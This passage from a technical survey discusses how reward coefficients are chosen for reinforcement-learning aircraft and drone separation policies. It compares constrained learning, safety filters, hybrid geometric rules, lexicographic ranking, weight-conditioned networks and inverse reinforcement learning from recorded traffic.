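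A fair objection to this test is that it takes a lot of computing time. With four coefficients, four extra values of each and five seeds, it needs 85 training runs. Brittain and Wei's policy for the crossings took almost four days to train, so 85 such runs would take most of a year on one machine. A group with a small budget could start with the one or two coefficients it is least sure about.

### What a separation paper should report

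Most useful reporting is far cheaper than that. Only one of the ten driving papers that Knox and colleagues studied closely gave a full account of its reward, discount factor, time step and rules for ending a run. For aircraft separation, a reader needs:

- the complete reward formula, with the unit of every distance and time
- every coefficient, along with the discount factor, the step length and what happens to an aircraft after a loss of separation
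- how the designers arrived at the values, including how many they tried and in what traffic
- the number of training seeds and the result for each, including the policies that the designers rejected
- results at several settings, with separate figures for losses of separation, NMACs, delay and instructions.

The first two would fit in a short table. That table would also have made D2MAV-A's slope clear if it had listed the penalty at one or two distances as a check.

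### Searching for rare failures

Average results, even when reported in full, are weak evidence about rare events. In two of its three test layouts, D2MAV-A had no losses of separation in 200 runs of 30 aircraft, or 6,000 flights. If we treat the flights as independent, the usual statistical rule (divide 3 by the number of trials) gives an upper limit of about one failure in 2,000 flights at 95% confidence. Showing a rate below one in a million would take 3 million flights without a failure, and the simulated traffic would have to resemble real traffic.

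Adaptive stress testing, which researchers developed to test ACAS X, can also be used to search for failures in a learned separation policy. The policy stays fixed while a second program varies factors the policy does not control, such as errors in measured position, delays in carrying out instructions, and turns by other aircraft. The program searches for the most likely disturbances that would cause a loss of separation.

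The search program has its own reward. At every step it receives the logarithm of the probability of the disturbance it chose, which is a small penalty for an ordinary error and a large one for a rare one. If the run ends without a failure, the program also receives a penalty based on how far apart the aircraft stayed, which guides it towards closer encounters. Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying probabilities, so among the sequences that end in failure, the most likely one scores highest. For example, a failure that needs three independent one-in-ten delays has a probability of 1 in 1,000, so it scores higher than one that needs a single 1-in-100,000 error.

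This would be a good way to compare coefficients. Designers could train policies at several settings, run the same search against each, and see how likely the worst discovered failure is. Of two policies with identical averages, one might fail only after a string of improbable errors, while the other might fail whenever a pilot responds 20 seconds late.

The method does not estimate how often failures occur overall, and failures may exist even if the search finds none. Its results also depend on the model of disturbances. If that model does not include intruders turning without warning, the search cannot show that the policy fails to cope with such turns. The search program's penalty for distance needs a coefficient too. A badly chosen value can make the search useless, but it cannot make the aircraft less safe.

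### What regulators ask

Regulators have not told designers how to choose a reward. The 2024 concept paper on machine learning from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) covers supervised and unsupervised learning and leaves reinforcement learning for later guidance. The FAA's roadmap for AI safety assurance, from the same year, sets out general principles, such as treating a system that stays fixed after training differently from one that keeps learning in service, but does not prescribe a method for setting coefficients.

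An applicant would therefore have to argue mainly from the finished policy's measured safety, much as practitioners recommend, so the quality of the tests matters more than the elegance of the reward. But an operator who later retrains the policy for a new sector or type of aircraft will need the coefficients, and the reasons for them, to know which can safely stay the same.

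## Methods that replace fixed weights

A weighted sum requires designers to put lost separation, delay and instructions on one scale. Several methods avoid this for at least one of the terms. Each still requires someone to choose a number or make a judgement, but some of these choices are easier to explain to a regulator than a penalty of 0.001.

### A limit instead of a penalty

Constrained learning keeps efficiency in the reward and turns safety into a limit. The learner maximises its expected return, J, while keeping the expected amount of lost separation, C, at or below a limit, d. Most implementations combine the two in a formula called the Lagrangian:

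L = J − λ × (C − d)

The multiplier λ does the work of the coefficient on lost separation, but the training program adjusts it after each batch of flights. A typical rule is

new λ = λ + η × (C − d), or 0 if that is negative

where η is a step size. The multiplier rises when lost separation exceeds the limit and falls when it doesn't. *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (2026), which deals with military missions, describes a version that also divides the objective by 1 + λ. This stops a large multiplier from inflating the updates.

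Of the invented policies A and B used earlier, A never changes speed and has 0.02 expected steps of lost separation per flight, while B makes 12 speed changes and has 0.004. If each speed change carries a penalty of 0.001, B scores higher only when λ is above 0.75. Suppose the limit is 0.01, η is 10 and λ starts at 0.7. The learner follows A, which is 0.01 over the limit, so λ rises to 0.7 + 10 × 0.01 = 0.8. The learner then switches to B, which is 0.006 under the limit, so λ falls to 0.74 and A scores higher again.

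If A and B were the only policies, training would never settle on either. The learner would follow B for about 62.5% of updates and A for the rest, which gives an average of exactly 0.01, although A breaks the limit and B is safer than the limit requires. Real traffic also allows policies in between, which should reduce the swings, but Choi, Aloor and colleagues warn in *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* that this kind of training is often unstable in practice.

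The designer now chooses the limit d instead of a penalty, and a regulator can discuss that limit directly. But because d limits an average, it still allows individual conflicts. A limit of 0.01 steps per flight allows one flight in a hundred to lose separation for one step, and all of those flights could be at the same crossing.

Strict limits are also hard to train for. If the limit is one loss of separation per million flights and each batch has 900 flights, a policy exactly at the limit would produce a loss of separation about once in 1,100 batches. Between these events, λ would drift slowly downwards with almost no evidence about safety.

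*Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with MAF-Net for Safe Trajectory Planning* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a Lagrangian with a limit of 0.01 for aircraft separation. The simulated aircraft fly at 400 knots and can turn by up to 30 degrees every 12 seconds to avoid moving thunderstorms and stay at least 5 nautical miles apart. The reward still has five hand-tuned weights, including −10 for losing separation, −8 for coming too close to a storm and −1 for the largest turn. The fixed weight and the Lagrange multiplier λ therefore both penalise lost separation.

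The table shows the results of 100 runs with eight aircraft. FMT is a path-planning method that involves no learning, and DDPG is a standard learning algorithm for continuous actions such as turns.

| Method | Lost separation | Too close to a storm | Reached the exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMT | 17% | 1% | 82% |
| DDPG | 1% | 15% | 84% |
| Constrained learner | 0% | 5% | 95% |
| Constrained learner with action filter | 0% | 1% | 99% |

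Of the methods compared here, DDPG is the closest to a fixed-weight baseline. But the constrained learner also differs from DDPG in how the aircraft share control, and Pang and colleagues did not test it without the multiplier, so the table cannot show how much the limit contributed. Without the filter, the constrained learner sometimes exceeded the limit after 14,000 of the 20,000 training episodes. The 100 test runs cannot confirm that it met the limit either. If the rates are shares of runs, zero losses of separation in 100 runs is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%.

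Pang and colleagues first define the 1% limit as a probability for each pair of aircraft at each time step, but later compare it with the total rate of violations. The difference matters because a pair with an independent 1% risk at each of the 150 steps in a run would have a 78% chance of at least one violation.

The constraint can apply to a goal other than safety. A team including Ni and Kamgarpour (2024) planned routes that minimise traffic complexity, a measure of how hard the traffic is to manage, and used the multiplier to enforce a limit on flying through climate-sensitive areas. The designer has to decide which goal gets a limit and which one the learner can sacrifice to meet it.

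### Safety filters

A safety filter checks each action before the aircraft carries it out. If the action would break a safety condition, the filter replaces it, regardless of how much reward it would earn. In principle, the designer can then drop the penalty for lost separation and use the reward only for efficiency.

Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act*, compared such an override with a Lagrangian learner that used the same safety condition. The simulated tasks were balancing a pendulum, balancing a pole on a cart and hovering a quadrotor. Even the best saved versions of the Lagrangian learner had violation rates of up to 35%. This illustrates the difference between limiting an average and checking every action, although none of the tasks involved other aircraft.

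For aircraft separation, a filter needs a model of how the ownship moves, an assumption about what the intruders will do, and good position data. Zongo and Wei (2026), in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, tested filtering with unreliable satellite navigation. About 65 delivery drones per run flew fixed routes in BlueSky and had to stay 100 metres apart. Their policy was trained on accurate positions, but in the tests an adversary shifted each reported coordinate by up to 60 metres to hide danger.

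The filter works out the most dangerous positions consistent with the reports, then calculates a safety margin:

h = d² − 100² + α × d × g

Here d is the distance between two drones in metres and g is the rate at which that distance changes, which is negative when the drones are getting closer. The filter allows an action only if the predicted margin one second later is at least 80% of its current value.

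The filter therefore has its own coefficient, α. If two drones approach head-on at 20 metres per second each, the margin reaches zero at a distance of 122 metres with α = 1, 241 metres with α = 5 and 812 metres with α = 20. A larger α makes the filter intervene earlier, much as a longer cut-off makes a proximity penalty apply earlier.

In the tests, this filter did not measurably improve safety, and with α = 20 it did worse than no filter. It nearly always found an action that met the condition, but the condition covers only the next second, and the prediction assumes that the other drone holds its speed. Zongo and Wei think the overrides disrupted longer manoeuvres that the policy had learned.

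The second design gave the policy the worst-case positions as input instead of changing its actions. Averaged over the levels of interference, near mid-air collisions (NMACs) fell from 0.24 to 0.02 per run, and changing α made almost no difference. The designer still has to choose how much position error to assume, and assuming 70% of the maximum gave the best results. With no interference, however, that setting raised NMACs from 0.02 to 0.08 per run, because the drones were reacting to dangers that did not exist.

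This second design relies on caution the policy learned from an ordinary reward with a penalty for violations, so the old coefficients still matter. Zongo and Wei expect the filter to lengthen flights too, but did not measure by how much. *Safe and Trustworthy Deep Reinforcement Learning for Aircraft Separation Assurance*, a 2023 thesis, also describes an add-on for trained separation policies. The add-on runs the network repeatedly with parts switched off at random, and also uses altered copies of the input, to allow for uncertainty without retraining.

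For air taxis, Choi and colleagues calculated in advance every combination of relative position, heading and speed from which two aircraft can still avoid each other. A filter based on this guarantees separation between two aircraft as long as both follow the model and cooperate. With three aircraft, each pair can be safe on its own even though no set of manoeuvres keeps all three apart. Choi and colleagues therefore use the filter to deal with the most urgent neighbour, and use learning to avoid conflicts involving several aircraft. The reward includes a penalty when at least two other aircraft are within a certain range, 4,600 feet in one set-up.

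A filter can also change what the policy learns. If it blocks every unsafe action from the start, the policy explores less and may settle on a poor strategy. Choi and colleagues leave the filter off for the first half of training, then switch it on with a safety distance that grows from zero to its full value. A policy trained without the results of unsafe actions may also come to depend on the filter. Haroon and colleagues discourage this by subtracting 100 from the reward whenever the filter overrides an action, so their method still uses a hand-set penalty.

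Pang and colleagues' tests of a heading filter give the clearest comparison for airliners. The filter replaces an unsafe heading with the nearest safe one, and penalises safe headings that are off course rather than towards the exit. Adding it to the constrained learner cut storm violations from 5% to 1% with eight aircraft. Adding the penalty alone gave 8%.

### Learning the settings of a geometric rule

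Hybrid methods use a geometric rule to calculate the avoidance manoeuvre and learning to choose the rule's settings. Ribeiro, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra (2022), in *Improving Algorithm Conflict Resolution Manoeuvres with Reinforcement Learning*, did this for drones with a rule called Modified Voltage Potential. The rule predicts where two aircraft will be at their closest, finds the shortest shift that would restore the minimum distance, and divides it by the time left to get the required velocity change. If two drones are due to pass 20 metres apart and the minimum is 50, the shift is 30 metres, which requires a velocity change of 0.5 metres per second with 60 seconds left, or 3 metres per second with 10 seconds left.

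Ribeiro and colleagues train a learner to adjust a geometric rule for avoiding conflicts between drones. For each situation, the learner chooses a look-ahead time between 0 and 600 seconds and decides whether the drone may change heading, speed or altitude. The reward is −1 if a loss of separation occurs anywhere in the airspace and 0 otherwise. It needs no proximity penalty to teach the learner how to avoid a conflict, because the geometric rule already does that. It also leaves out efficiency, so no coefficient is needed to weigh efficiency against safety. For comparison, they ran the rule with a fixed look-ahead time of 300 seconds, the single value that worked best in their training scenarios.

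The system was trained with 576 drones in the air at once over 144 square nautical miles, then tested with 288, 576 and 863. It had fewer losses of separation than the fixed rule at all three densities, but considerably more conflicts, longer flights and slightly more severe losses. The extra conflicts came from drones manoeuvring more often and getting in one another's way.

When the learner could change only heading and speed, its average look-ahead time was 426 seconds. When it could also change altitude, it changed all three in about half of its manoeuvres, with an average look-ahead time of 137 seconds. Putting the average times into the fixed rule did not improve it, so the benefit came from adapting to each situation. Climbing was unusually effective because all the drones started at the same altitude, which may not be true elsewhere.

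Ribeiro and colleagues left efficiency out of the reward partly because they would have had to decide how one loss of separation compares with a large detour. An operator who wanted shorter flights would still have to decide this. The hybrid method removes the need to reward the intermediate steps of avoidance, but the designer has to trust the geometry of the rule instead.

### Safety first, efficiency second

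Another option is to rank the goals. The learner compares policies on safety first and considers efficiency only among equally safe policies, so it needs no weights to trade one goal against the other. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, developed algorithms for this and proved that they converge to policies that are optimal under such a ranking. *Lexicographic Descent* (2024), which tests a related method on automated driving, explains that a weighted sum with finite weights generally still allows trade-offs between goals of different rank.

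*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) points out that a strict ranking puts even the smallest gain in the first goal ahead of any gain in the second. Policy B, with 12 speed changes and 0.004 steps of lost separation, would therefore rank below a policy with 1,000 speed changes and 0.0039 steps of lost separation.

Exact ties are also rare, and simulations can only estimate how safe a policy is. If each loss lasts one step and losses are independent, it would take about three million simulated flights of each policy to tell 0.0040 from 0.0041 with reasonable confidence. The designer therefore needs a tolerance within which two policies count as equally safe.

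The choice between policies B and C depends on that tolerance. Policy C makes 6 speed changes and has 0.008 steps of lost separation. With a tolerance of 0.003, B ranks higher because it counts as safer. With a tolerance of 0.005, the two tie on safety and C ranks higher because it makes fewer speed changes. The tolerance works much like the limit in constrained learning, except that the cutoff it sets moves with the safest policy found so far.

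Aviation has used priority ordering mainly in optimisation. The 2022 review *UAS in the Airspace* describes a method for traffic near airports that ranks the performance measures and solves two problems in turn, scheduling aircraft without conflicts and planning efficient landing paths. Tests of priority ordering in learned policies come from other fields, so it has not been compared with a fixed-weight separation policy.

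### Weights as an input

A weight-conditioned policy takes the reward weights as input along with the state. During training, the program picks new weights at the start of each run and calculates the reward with them, so a single network learns to behave differently at different weights. *Integrated Noise and Safety Management in UAM* (2025) used ten policies to examine the trade-off between separation and noise in South Austin. One weight-conditioned network could replace all ten, and an operator could change the balance without retraining.

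Haroon and colleagues tested a weight-conditioned network on pendulum, cart and quadrotor tasks, where one weight balances stability against how rarely the controller acts. They trained this network for two million steps, and separate networks at 11 weights for a million steps each. The single network came within 1–8% of the separate ones with 2/11 of the training steps. They trained it with only one seed, so it is unclear how reliable the 1–8% figure is. *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (2026) applies the idea to trucks, but the method has not had a comparable test in aircraft separation.

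Sharing one network can make training slower and less stable, because conflicting goals can pull the network's updates in opposite directions (*Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). The designer also has to choose the range of weights for training. In *The Operable Pareto Front* (2026), a study of drones that process data for users on the ground, weights beyond what is physically achievable have no further effect. The same might be true over South Austin at separation weights below 0.8, where the aircraft were already staying at the top level.

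The weights are still part of a weighted sum, so no setting can produce a compromise like policy D. Their meaning also still depends on how the designer scaled the terms, so an operator would need to see the expected delay and lost separation at each setting, not just the weights. Testing takes more work because every setting the operator can select has to be safe, including when aircraft in the same airspace use different settings.

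Conventional optimisation has long offered a similar control. *Disjunctive linear separation conditions and mixed-integer formulations for aircraft conflict resolution* (2019) uses a weight to balance changes of speed against changes of heading. The decision-maker can change the weight and solve the problem again. Minimum separation is a built-in requirement, so the weight affects only how aircraft avoid each other.

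### Weights inferred from recorded traffic

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from experts' recorded decisions by looking for the costs under which those decisions would make sense. In *Inverse Optimal Planning for Air Traffic Control*, Tolstaya, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019) applied it to three days of arrivals at Seattle-Tacoma airport in January 2016. They assumed that the probability of a flight path is proportional to exp(−cost), so a path whose cost is 1 lower than another's is about 2.7 times as likely.

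Tolstaya and colleagues defined the cost of a path as its length plus penalties for where it goes and how close it comes to other aircraft. They divided the airspace into small cells, each with an initial cost of 100. A planner then found a route for each recorded flight between the same start and end points. The method raised the cost of cells that only the planner had used and lowered the cost of cells that only the real aircraft had used. After many flights, the planner's routes followed the real arrival routes closely, while those of a planner that minimised only path length matched them less closely.

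Tolstaya and colleagues learned the spacing between aircraft in a similar way, starting from deliberately cautious thresholds of 7.5 kilometres horizontally and 3 kilometres vertically. The learned spacing replaces hand-set distances in the proximity penalty, but they still set the penalty's scaling factor by hand, to 1. They did not compare the learned costs with hand-set weights.

Lepird had inferred weights by asking experts to compare designs. Using recorded traffic avoids interviews, but the records only show what controllers did under the conditions at the time. Three days of January data cover few combinations of wind, runway and traffic. A cell may get a high penalty because controllers avoid it for a good reason, or because nobody needed it that week. Tolstaya and colleagues suggest that other aircraft could use the empty areas, but that would require knowing why they were empty.

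Controllers rarely let aircraft lose separation, so the recordings contain little evidence of how bad they consider it, even though these cases matter most for safety. A learned distance may reflect the gap controllers are comfortable keeping rather than the smallest safe one. Tolstaya and colleagues also note that in inverse reinforcement learning, the same behaviour can be optimal under many different rewards. Their assumption about probabilities helps choose among those rewards but does not make up for the missing data.

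Radar tracks reflect both the controller's decisions and the pilot's response. *Modeling Cyber-Physical Human Systems* (Albaba and Yildiz, 2019) cites earlier findings that only 13% of pilots' reactions matched the model behind TCAS, and that pilots sometimes ignore controllers' instructions. A method that learns from tracks alone could mistake a pilot's late turn for a controller's preference. Recording the instructions as well would help distinguish the controller's decisions from the pilot's response.
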